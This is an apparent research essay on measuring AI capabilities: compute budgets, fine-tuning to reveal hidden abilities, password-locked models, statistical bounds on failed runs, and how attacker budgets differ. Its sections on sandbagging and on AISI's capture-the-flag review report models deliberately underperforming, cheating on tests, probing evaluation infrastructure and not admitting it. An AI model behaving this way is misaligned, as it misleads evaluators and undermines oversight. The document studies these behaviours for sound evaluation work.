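Redwood Research bases its objection on the distinction between spending more to do more work and spending more to improve the odds of success on the same task. Suppose one model spends $5 on a one-hour task and its successor spends $20 on a four-hour task. Spending has quadrupled, but so has the cost of hiring a person to do the task, and at $120 an hour both models cost about 4% as much as the human. Redwood found no rise in this ratio at models' 50% horizons, so it thinks most of the extra spending pays for more work.

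Ord had already allowed for task length by using an hourly cost, so the two sides disagree about whether that cost has risen. Redwood's comparison addresses this more directly, because Ord compared models with long and short horizons but did not plot hourly cost against release date, which he says somebody should do. His chart covers only a small selection of models, and he suspected that the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models, which include the most expensive points on the chart, were too high.

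Ord's observation about individual models holds even if the average cost at the horizon stays the same from one generation to the next, because the last part of a model's horizon can still cost far more than the rest. Failures add to the cost. METR describes a measure, cost-of-pass, that divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. At a 50% success rate, each success costs twice as much as an attempt, so a model that costs $120 an hour in attempts costs $240 for each hour of completed work.

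A better test would plot cost against time horizon for many models, using the prices users paid, and compare successive generations at both the sweet spot and the 50% horizon. If the cost at the 50% horizon rose faster than human wages for the same tasks, Ord would be right about the trend. If only the cost of the final gains rose, new models could still do most of their work cheaply, but an evaluator who stopped at the sweet spot would miss abilities that someone with more money could use.

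## What further training reveals or adds

An evaluator can also spend compute on fine-tuning the model before the test. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, may not answer a question or use a tool even when it has the necessary knowledge. A finished product often refuses dangerous requests, and a refusal looks like a failure in the results. A model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). The right prompt sometimes solves these problems, but nobody can try every prompt. Fine-tuning on examples of good work can change the model's behavior without the need to find that prompt.

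If a model scores higher after further training, the training either revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. In the first case, the earlier score understated the model's ability, and a user who can't train the model might still find a prompt that brings it out. In the second case, the earlier score was accurate, and the risk comes mainly from people who can train the model themselves.

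In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction for prompts. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to exhibit the capability, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply it. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

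### GPT-4 before and after post-training

Post-training is the training a developer does after the main run, for example to make a model follow instructions. METR (2024) measured how much it had improved GPT-4 by running the base model and two released versions on 195 agent tasks, such as repairing a server or building a small web service. All three used the same simple scaffold and were allowed 500,000 tokens per task. The base model solved 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 release solved 30%.

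METR then tried to improve on this release with better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. METR had trained this model on nearly 9,000 human ratings. The success rate rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. This rate and the earlier one each have a margin of error of about 6 points, so if we treat them as independent, the results are compatible with a gain of anywhere from zero to about 16 points.

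The gain from OpenAI's post-training was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before testing it. More tentatively, it suggested that large further gains are hard to achieve once a developer has done this well.

The first gain may be overestimated, because METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model and kept some groups of tasks only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one task in the group. The second may be underestimated, because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface and skipped some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. METR could also compare only the finished versions, so we can't tell how much of the first gain came from abilities the model already had and how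 much from abilities that further training added.

Both kinds of gain look larger for later models. MIRI reports that on three science and mathematics benchmarks, an ordinary model would need about ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model of similar size. METR's agents stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, whereas the newer models that AISI and Irregular tested needed 10 to 50 million to solve some tasks. The 8-point gain is therefore a poor guide to how much an outside team could improve a current model.

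### Abilities hidden behind a password

To check whether fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities, researchers need a model whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training them to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a weak one when it didn't. For programming, they used a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, which learned to write good programs when given the password and otherwise to imitate Pythia-1B, a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password.

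On tasks that require a long answer, training repeatedly on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. For programming, mathematics and explaining errors in code, 512 examples were not much better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU required more because a one-letter answer contains less information than a whole solution and is easier to memorise.

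The MMLU model also shows that a sensible prompt can fail where fine-tuning works. Its prompts included a correctly solved example, which often helps a model, but the researchers had trained this one to answer badly despite the example. Fine-tuning still recovered most of the hidden performance. The researchers did not try to make their models resist cleverer prompts, so the study doesn't show that prompting in general would have failed.

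The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password, however many examples they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem will arise whenever a model can do something better than the people or models available to demonstrate it.

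An evaluator who has no good examples but can recognise a correct answer can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successes. In one version, the researchers had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best answers, and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining errors. It worked much less well on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and almost never produced a correct solution to reward. A model that solves one problem in a thousand would average fewer than one correct solution in 640 attempts, so nearly all of the 64 answers it learned from would be wrong.

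These locks may also be easier to open than natural ones, because the researchers added them by fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may be unusually good at undoing its own effects. To test this, they trained very small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, which was still not much. The researchers had also trained the strong behaviour specifically for each task, which may have made it easier to bring back than an ability a model picked up incidentally.

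### How to tell revealing from teaching

The password experiments suggest measuring how little training is enough to raise a model's score. If a model that wrote poor programs writes good ones after training on four examples, those examples can't have taught it to program. An evaluator could fine-tune separate copies of the model on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and see where the score rises.

Training examples vary in how much information they contain, so *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) counts bits instead of examples. The model predicts each training answer before it trains on it, and the researchers add up its prediction loss, in bits, over all the answers. They then subtract the loss that would remain with the final model. The difference, called excess description length, measures how much predictive information the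 model took from the data.

Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It starts by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and ends by giving the right answer a probability of 95%, with a loss of about 0.07 bits. The excess is its total loss above that final level. If the model reaches the final level after five questions, the excess is 5 × (1 − 0.07), or about 5 bits. If it improves gradually and averages 0.5 bits over all 1,000 questions, the excess is about 430 bits. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, but a model that needs only five questions probably knew most of the answers already. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that in real models, bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that a few bits from a single example were sometimes enough to bring out much of an existing ability.

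Another approach limits how many of the model's parameters the training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. If each parameter is stored in 16 bits, 100 of them hold 200 bytes, about as much as a long sentence. That is too little to contain a new subject, so the model must already have had most of what produced the gain. Ten thousand parameters hold 20,000 bytes, the length of a short essay, so it is less clear that the model already had what produced the rest.

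An evaluator can also check whether the gain carries over to tasks that the training didn't cover. If a model trained on 500 French words also gets better at translating thousands of others, it probably knew those others already, whereas a model that improves only on the 500 has just learned the words it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this kind of carryover in models that had been trained to perform well only when given a password. They found that training on 512 examples from one area, such as one branch of mathematics, usually recovered as much performance in the other areas as training on examples from all of them, often even when each area had its own password.

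Both tests can fail on harder cases:

- **A small new fact.** A model fails to get into a server until someone trains it on the server's password. This takes very little data, so it looks like revealing. But the gain doesn't carry over to other servers, which shows that the training supplied the answer.
- **A small missing piece.** A programming model fails every task involving a certain tool because the tool's commands changed after its training ended. A few examples fix this, and the gain carries over to every task with the tool. Both tests suggest that the ability was already there, although the model has learned something new.
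- **A hidden ability that is hard to reach.** The MMLU model needed hundreds of examples even though the researchers knew that the ability was present. Training on problems from outside the locked areas also did little to unlock any of the models. By these tests, someone who didn't know about the lock might have concluded that the ability was absent and had to be taught.

In the second case, the distinction hardly matters for safety, because anyone able to fine-tune the model or paste a few examples into a prompt could supply what is missing. In the third case, the evaluator could give the same training to a comparison model that almost certainly lacks the ability. If that model improves just as much, the examples probably taught the ability. If it barely improves, the original model must already have had something that helped, though that may be general skill at learning rather than the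 hidden ability.

### Equal training before a comparison

Two models with the same token budget during a test can be unequally prepared for it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Among models with the same training compute, those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, than earlier ones. These gains looked like rapid progress in training methods.

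The researchers suspected that developers had started to include material resembling the tests, such as questions with answers, in the main training, though not necessarily the test questions themselves. They therefore fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained much more from this extra training. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, and neither difference was statistically significant.

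The researchers also produced the same kind of lead artificially by fine-tuning older models on this data. The fine-tuned models led their original versions by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When the researchers then fine-tuned both versions, the lead disappeared.

Every Pythia model had scored no better than guessing on MMLU, so increasing their size seemed to make no difference. After the fine-tuning, Pythia followed much the same upward trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, which showed that the chance-level scores had hidden real differences between the Pythia models.

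On MMLU, the extra training seems mostly to have revealed what the models already knew. In the usual test, the model sees a list of answers and has to give the letter of the right one. The researchers also tried a version that only checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. In this version, even without fine-tuning, the older models did about as well as the newer ones. They had the knowledge but were bad at choosing letters. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin report in *Fine-Tune on the Format* that many small models and models partway through training have the same trouble producing the right letter.

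For GSM8K, we can't be so sure that the older models could already do the arithmetic. The fine-tuning data contained 200 million tokens, and the models went through it three times. That is only 0.06% of the main training for a model trained on a trillion tokens, but it is plenty to teach arithmetic methods. The newer and older models performed equally well after fine-tuning, which supports the view that different preparation caused the gap, but the older models may have learned the methods during fine-tuning.

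Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned this adjustment into a general method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, giving every model the same data, and compared the resulting rankings. On average, two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order without the fine-tuning and about 88% with it. (These percentages are converted from Kendall's tau, the paper's measure of rank agreement, which rose from 0.52 to 0.76.) Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

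Zhang and colleagues found that how well a base model predicted ordinary text was a good guide to its ranking after fine-tuning, which suggests that heavy fine-tuning doesn't simply make models alike in ways that have little to do with their quality. But the team had excluded six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as more than 20% of models failing to improve, and this probably made the method look somewhat better. The models also had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests were multiple-choice, so we don't know whether the rankings of large agents would become equally consistent.

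Equal training also changes what developers gain from preparing for a test. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) models a benchmark as a game in which the designer chooses the rules and developers then decide how much to invest in raising their scores. Under current rules, the game has no equilibrium, because some developer can always do better by changing its investment. If the designer fine-tunes every model before ranking it, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which models are ranked by underlying quality. The public leaderboard *LM-Harmony* already fine-tunes models before ranking them.

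Zhang and colleagues describe their method as a measure of a model's potential, and they recommend using it alongside ordinary testing. A company that wants to adapt a model to its own work needs to know this potential, and so does an evaluator worried about what people who have the weights could do with the model. Someone who will use the model without further training needs the ordinary score. The method requires training data, which many newer benchmarks don't provide, and permission to fine-tune, which some commercial developers don't easily give.

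### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

Fine-tuning, better scaffolds and longer runs can all raise a score, and it helps to express their effects in a common unit. Davidson (2023) and his co-authors used the compute-equivalent gain for this purpose. It is the number by which a developer would have to multiply the training compute to get the same improvement without the technique:

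CEG = C′ / C,

where C is the training compute of the model that uses the technique, and C′ is the training compute that an otherwise similar model would need to match it. If a model trained with 10^24 operations scores 55% with a new scaffold, and reaching 55% without the scaffold would take 5 × 10^24, the gain is 5. The range of five to twenty that AISI cites for elicitation techniques is in this unit.

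A technique's compute-equivalent gain depends on the task and the size of the model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older base models started to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. After training on 64,000 example questions, models did so at about 5.6 × 10^20, a compute-equivalent gain of about 23 at the point where models start to beat guessing. Judging by the letter-free test, much of this gain came from learning to answer in the right format, so the same training might not help on a task where format isn't an obstacle.

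Inference compute can also replace some training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson, whose work MIRI cites, estimated that a developer could use about a tenth of the training compute and keep similar performance by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. MIRI's 2026 post, which Fernando Ruiloba Portilla wrote as a fellow there, compares this estimate with newer data on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and reports that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 10^1.4, or 25, times as much inference compute.

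In the post's own figures, the models with more training needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70%, while those with a tenth of the training needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many (10^1.16), rather than 25. Both ratios fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, so the discrepancy doesn't overturn the post's conclusion.

These ratios also count tokens, and a smaller model usually uses less computation per token. If a developer divides extra training compute evenly between more parameters and more data, a model with ten times the training compute has about √10, or 3.2, times as many parameters. The less-trained model would then need only 4 to 8 times as much inference compute, despite processing 14 to 25 times as many tokens. Models with more training compute may also be newer and benefit from better methods, in which case some of the advantage that the post attributes to training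 compute comes from those methods.

Whether the exchange saves compute overall depends on the number of tasks, because a developer trains a model once but runs inference for every task. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters, trained with 10^25 operations, needs 1 million tokens for a task, while a model with 30 billion parameters, trained with 10^24 operations, needs 14 million. At two operations per parameter per token, the smaller model uses about 6 × 10^17 more operations on each task. After around 14 million tasks, this extra inference would cancel out the 9 × 10^24 operations saved in training. The smaller model would therefore use less compute overall for somebody who wants a few thousand tasks done, but more for a developer with enough users to exceed 14 million tasks.

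Extra inference compute can substitute for training compute only if the smaller model can do the tasks at all. In MIRI's data, models with more training compute reach higher scores at any given inference budget. Once the smaller model's score plateaus, no number of additional tokens will make up for the difference in training.

The exchange also works better on some tasks than on others. The post compares two OpenAI models released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the second of which had about nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens, so longer reasoning widened the gap between them. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that hold conversations and use tools, the smaller model gained more. Overall, the larger model tended to benefit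 more on the harder benchmarks, though the exact ratios are uncertain because each comparison uses only two reasoning settings per model.

Extra reasoning also can't supply a fact that the model never learned and can't look up or work out, but training on the right material or adding a search tool can. When the model sometimes produces the right answer, extra compute at inference may replace more training than MIRI's figures suggest, because its data don't cover taking many samples and checking each one.

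## What zero successes can show

Longer runs, repeated attempts, a better scaffold and further training can each turn a failure into a success. An evaluator who has tried some of these without success must decide whether to report that the model lacks the capability.

Developers have relied heavily on reports of zero successes. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), their main case for the safety of their systems at the time was that the systems couldn't cause a catastrophe even if nobody tried to prevent it, which is called an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes the usual form of this argument. A red team, playing the part of attackers, works out how someone could cause harm with the model, then designs proxy tasks chosen so that a model that fails them couldn't carry out the attack either. The developer then shows that the model fails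 these tasks even after fine-tuning.

For a model that has failed every run, the argument has five premises:

1. The evaluator made enough runs.
2. Each run had enough compute.
3. The scaffold and tools were adequate.
4. The model was trying.
5. The tasks represent the capability.

Therefore, the model lacks the capability.

A score of zero looks the same whichever premise is false, so each one needs its own check.

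### Were there enough runs?

However many runs have failed, the next one might succeed. The evaluator can calculate how high the success rate could plausibly be. If a model succeeds with probability p on each run, it fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

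| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Ten failures in a row are weak evidence that a model can't do a task, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail ten straight runs about 6% of the time. *R-BED* (2026) gives the number of runs without a success needed to bring the upper bound on the success rate below a target: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) points out that a series of failures can support a claim that the rate is below a stated tolerance, but not that it is zero. For example, a model that succeeds on average once in 200 runs has a 22% chance of failing all 299 runs needed for the 1% bound.

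Low success rates matter because people can try more than once. By the pass@k formula, a model that succeeds on 1% of runs has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) makes the same point about deployment, noting that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

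We can combine the two formulas. If an evaluator has seen n failures and an attacker will make k runs under the same protocol, the upper bound on the attacker's chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.05^(k/n).

If an evaluator makes 300 runs and all of them fail, an attacker could still have a substantial chance of succeeding at least once. Assuming runs are independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on that chance is about 10% for an attacker who makes 10 runs, 63% for one who makes 100 and 95% for one who makes 300. To get the bound below 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 times as many runs as the attacker, all of them failures.

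The way evaluators count runs can also make the bound look stronger than it is. Five failures on each of 60 tasks add up to 300 failures, but these bound only the average success rate across the tasks, at 1%. The model could still solve one of the tasks 45% of the time and never solve the others, because its average would then be 0.75%.

Picking out the unsolved tasks after a test can also make chance failures look like inability. Suppose a model's true success rate is 45% on each of 100 tasks. With five runs per task, it will fail every run on about five of them by chance, and an evaluator might then list those five as beyond its ability. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) corrects for this by replacing the 3/n rule with ln(M/0.05)/n for M tasks with n runs each. With 100 tasks, lowering the bound to 1% for all the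 unsolved ones takes about 760 runs per task instead of 300. With only five runs per task, the exact version of the corrected bound is 78%, so it rules out only success rates above that.

The two-success threshold that McFadyen and colleagues used for reach is sensible for comparing models but wrong for showing that a model lacks an ability. A model with a 10% success rate would get fewer than two successes in five runs 92% of the time.

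Evaluators also need to decide in advance what happens after a success. An evaluator who dismisses each success as a fluke and restarts the count will eventually record ten failures in a row, even with a model that usually succeeds. A bound calculated for a fixed number of tests may also lose its guarantee if the evaluator keeps checking it to decide when to stop. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) introduces a bound that remains valid no matter when the developer stops testing. It addresses a related problem, the chance that the next test reveals a kind of failure nobody has seen before.

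These bounds apply only to the budget and protocol tested. In the earlier example of a task that needs 8 million tokens, 300 failed runs of 2 million tokens each would give an upper bound of 1% on the success rate. The bound would be correct for runs of 2 million tokens, but the model might still succeed on most runs of 10 million.

### Did each run have enough compute?

Evaluators usually check whether the capability curve has flattened, but this doesn't work for a task with no successes. Its curve is zero at every budget up to the cap, so it looks like a plateau. Jorgensen and colleagues found that success on a single task climbs steeply over a narrow range of budgets, so an evaluator may see no early successes even if the model could do the task with a larger budget.

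The evaluator can instead look at how the runs ended. If all 100 runs failed and 40 of them reached the cap, any of those 40 might have succeeded if allowed to continue. The other 60 stopped for other reasons, so a higher cap alone would not have changed them, provided the model wasn't pacing itself to fit the budget. The observed success rate could therefore have been anywhere from zero to 40% with a higher cap. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs with oracle feedback, about 14% of the failures on FrontierMath had used up their tokens, compared with 39% on TerminalBench, so a higher cap could have turned a larger share of the TerminalBench failures into successes.

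Partial progress also helps in interpreting zero successes. On The Last Ones, AISI counts how many of the 32 steps a model completes, which distinguishes a run that is still completing steps when it reaches the cap from one that has been stuck for hours. If runs are still progressing at the cap, a few much longer runs will be more informative than hundreds of repeats at the same cap.

### Could the model have succeeded with this scaffold and these tools?

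Sometimes a model scores zero because the task is impossible. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber task that no model could solve because AISI had accidentally misconfigured it. To rule this out, the evaluator can have a person, or a script with a known solution, complete each task in the same environment with the same tools. The evaluator can also include an easier task that uses the same tools and that the model is known to complete. If the model fails that task too, the scaffold is probably at fault.

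A scaffold may work and still be poor. McFadyen and colleagues list several methods that theirs didn't use, such as splitting a run into branches or using a checker to guide the search. The evaluator can't try every method, but according to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, it only needs to do at least as well as the people whose misuse it is worried about. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more skill and labour than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse a model, but it doesn't have more than the open-source community, whose methods will also improve after the test. Redwood therefore recommends repeating the evaluation as methods improve, which helps only if the developer still controls the model.

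Better elicitation can also provide more evidence than extra runs. Kaur gives an illustrative example in which a procedure brings out harmful behaviour in 90% of trials with a dangerous model and 10% with an acceptable one. One harmless trial then reduces the odds that the tested model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If a fixed set of prompts instead produces harm in only 0.1% of trials with the dangerous model and 0.05% with the acceptable one, the same reduction takes about 4,400 harmless trials.

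### Was the model trying?

Adding runs helps very little if a model is sandbagging. If it holds back whenever it faces a certain kind of task, it fails the 300th run for the same reason as the first. The 1% bound then applies to its success rate while it is holding back, and is weak evidence of what it could do otherwise.

Redwood Research distinguishes sandbagging from more widespread kinds of underperformance. A model that refuses dangerous requests will probably refuse many of them, so developers can train this out by including some dangerous tasks when they train it to be helpful. Ordinary training is less likely to correct sandbagging, because a model might do it only on the few tasks that matter most.

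Redwood lists three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging. The model may be unable to come up with the strategy, its scores may follow the trend set by earlier models, or it may do well on easy problems and badly on hard ones, as models normally do. A sandbagging model would struggle to produce the last two patterns. If it held back on only a few tasks, those scores would stand out, and if it held back on many, developers trying to improve it would probably train the behaviour away. But these patterns help only when evaluators know roughly what score to expect, which they often don't for unusual tasks.

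The argument that models can't come up with the strategy has weakened. Redwood wrote that the models of the time were barely capable of such reasoning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites research in which leading models behaved differently during evaluations and could adjust their performance to resemble weaker systems.

If an evaluator can't rule out sandbagging, the next option is fine-tuning. Redwood expects this to work when the model would also sandbag on the training tasks and the training penalises it for doing so. Removing the behaviour should then take few examples, since "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn. Redwood also describes several situations in which fine-tuning may fail:

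- **The training misses the relevant task.** Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one task, and that task is in the test half, the training never penalises it.
- **The demonstrations are worse than the model.** As in the password experiments, weak demonstrations may bring out only part of what a model can do. Even when people are as good as the model, their methods may not suit it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did.
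- **Nobody can recognise good work.** Reinforcement learning won't reliably improve performance if graders can't tell a strong attempt from a deliberately weak one.
- **The ability is hard to train directly.** A model might learn to do something over the course of a month-long run, while developers can only train it on much shorter ones.

Redwood also considers the more speculative possibility that a highly capable model could interfere with its own training.

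Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested several methods of detecting models made to underperform. In their main game, one team prepared five models, some of them password-locked to underperform on certain tasks, and another team had to identify which ones. The second team classified only one of the five correctly using transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity, and two when it could also fine-tune the models.

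Although the second team lost, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task being evaluated restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Training on other tasks, or training the models not to refuse, didn't work. This fits Redwood's condition that the training has to cover the tasks on which the model is holding back. The team did badly at detection partly because fine-tuning also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That ambiguity matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know how well the model can perform.

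This result has several limitations. Both sandbagging models in the main game came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the tasks had clear right answers. The demonstrations came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, and an evaluator testing the strongest model available would have to find good demonstrations elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to fix than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. Still, collecting a few good demonstrations takes little effort compared with hundreds of long runs, so an evaluator who reports a zero without training the model on them has skipped an easy check. If the model still scores zero after that training, sandbagging is less likely, though not impossible.

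### Do the tasks represent the capability?

A model can fail every task in a test and still have the ability the test was meant to measure. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. The case relied on tests of stealth and of situational awareness, roughly the model's understanding of its own circumstances. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining the case and described their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

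The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model doesn't robustly show the stealth of a top human on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks this ability in deployment. They reached a similar verdict on situational awareness. They chose not to put numbers on these judgements because the probabilities would be highly subjective and the tests overlap.

They also questioned whether severe harm requires much stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody had to hide anything, because the company already had access to those computers and the ordinary checks missed the mistake. An AI with similar access might not need stealth either, in which case a low score on the stealth tests would be little reassurance.

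The best check is to have people who didn't design the tasks look for other ways to cause the same harm. The proxy tasks also need to be no harder than the real task, since a model that fails a harder task might still pass an easier one. Testing the steps of a task separately can also help. If a model fails a long attack but can do most of the steps individually, a person might be able to help it through the rest. If it fails even the simplest steps, the evidence that it can't carry out the attack is much stronger.

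### Not observed, unlikely or absent

The wording of a report should depend on how many of these checks the evaluator has made.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Not observed at this budget | "No success in 10 runs of up to 10 million tokens each" | An accurate record of the runs, the protocol and how each run ended |
| Unlikely within a stated budget | "At most a 10% chance of any success in 10 runs of up to 10 million tokens each" | About 300 independent failures at that cap, a solvable task, a competent scaffold and fine-tuning against sandbagging |
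| Absent | "The model can't do this at any budget" | A reason why the model can't do it, because failures alone are not enough |

Ten failures are enough for the first claim. To say that success is unlikely, the evaluator has to state the total budget as well as the cap on each run. After 300 failures, success may be unlikely for someone who makes 10 runs, but the same data are consistent with a 63% chance for someone who makes 100. The claim applies to longer runs only if the evaluator has grounds for extrapolating to a larger cap. If the tasks are only a proxy for the danger, the claim covers only the proxy until someone justifies the connection.

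Kaur argues that no number of failures can show that a model is incapable under every elicitation procedure. A model that can produce the tested output, but does so very rarely, will fail almost as often as one that can't produce it at all. But if a capable model would almost always succeed at a simple task with a well-tested scaffold, a few failures are strong evidence that the model being tested can't do the task under those conditions.

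Showing that a model lacks an ability under all conditions requires explaining why it can't succeed. A model that accepts only text can't recognise a face in a photograph, no matter how many tokens it uses, unless somebody gives it a tool that describes images. For most dangerous abilities, no such simple explanation is available. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* notes that developers could in theory argue inability from an understanding of how the system works, but have usually relied on tests.

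### When a success isn't real

Evaluators can also credit a model with an ability it doesn't have. The answer may have been in its training data, or the model may have cheated. One false success in 300 runs is enough to change the result from "not observed" to "observed".

AISI reviewed runs on capture-the-flag tasks, whose rules limit what a model may do to find the flag. Every model it checked tried to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for the solution, attacking a system that wasn't the target or probing the evaluation software for the answer. The model given the impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more often, and AISI thinks the details of their training matter more than capability alone.

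When asked, the models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore used a second model to monitor the records of the runs, and it reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations. To the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected its published results, though it could have missed some. AISI also reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

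Reviewing successes by hand is practical when they are rare. If a model succeeds once in 300 runs, the evaluator can read that transcript closely and repeat the task with a different flag, so that a memorised answer would fail. The evaluator can also cut off internet access to guard against copied solutions.

If a success turns out to be false, the evaluator should not count the run as an ordinary failure. A model that finds the answer online after ten minutes may never have tried to solve the task properly, so nobody knows whether it would have succeeded. The evaluator should close the shortcut and run the task again. The cheating may also be evidence of a different ability, since a model that breaks into the evaluator's server instead of the target has still shown that it can break into a server.

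## Whose budget the test should match

A negative result applies only to the budget tested, and some attackers can pay for far more than others. An evaluation of whether a model can do something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose money and skills the model has to work with.

### One curve, four answers

Suppose a model completes 5% of a set of attack tasks at $10 per task, and every tenfold increase in spending adds 12 percentage points. Suppose also that the developer can run its own model at half the price it charges outsiders. The table applies these invented figures to four kinds of user.

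| Who runs the model | Spending per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user | $10 | 5% |
| A small criminal group | $100,000 | 53% |
| A state | $10 million | 77% |
| The developer | $10 million, at cost | 81% |

If the threshold for extra safeguards were 50%, the model would be far below it for the ordinary user and above it for the other three. An evaluator who spent $100 per task would measure 17%. For a real model, the figures for the largest budgets would be mostly guesswork. AISI's comparison of time horizons covered a twentyfold range of budgets, while this table covers a millionfold range.

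These users differ in access as well as money. An attacker who rents a model through the developer's service has to get past its safeguards and its rate limits, which cap how much one account can use in a given time. Anyone with the weights avoids both and can also fine-tune the model. The developer also has unreleased versions.

What else the money could buy also matters. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for its NanoGPT test, $10 million pays for about 67,000 hours of expert work, or 33 people for a year. No state would spend that much on a model to attack a network that one expert could break into in 20 hours. A state's budget matters mainly for tasks that its own experts couldn't do, or could do only much more slowly or at greater expense. A small group may not be able to recruit experts at all, so a much cheaper run could add more to its abilities than a $10 million run would add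 to a state's.

### Budgets that are out of reach today

A task that only a state can afford now may be affordable for a small group later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how the cost of reaching a given score on three benchmarks had changed, from records of how many tokens models used and archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It left out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. The cost fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. If that continued, a task that costs $10 million today would cost between $10,000 and $80,000 in three years, which the small group in the table could pay.

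The estimates for individual benchmarks are much less certain than this range suggests. The table gives 90% confidence intervals in brackets, and its last column extends each rate for three years.

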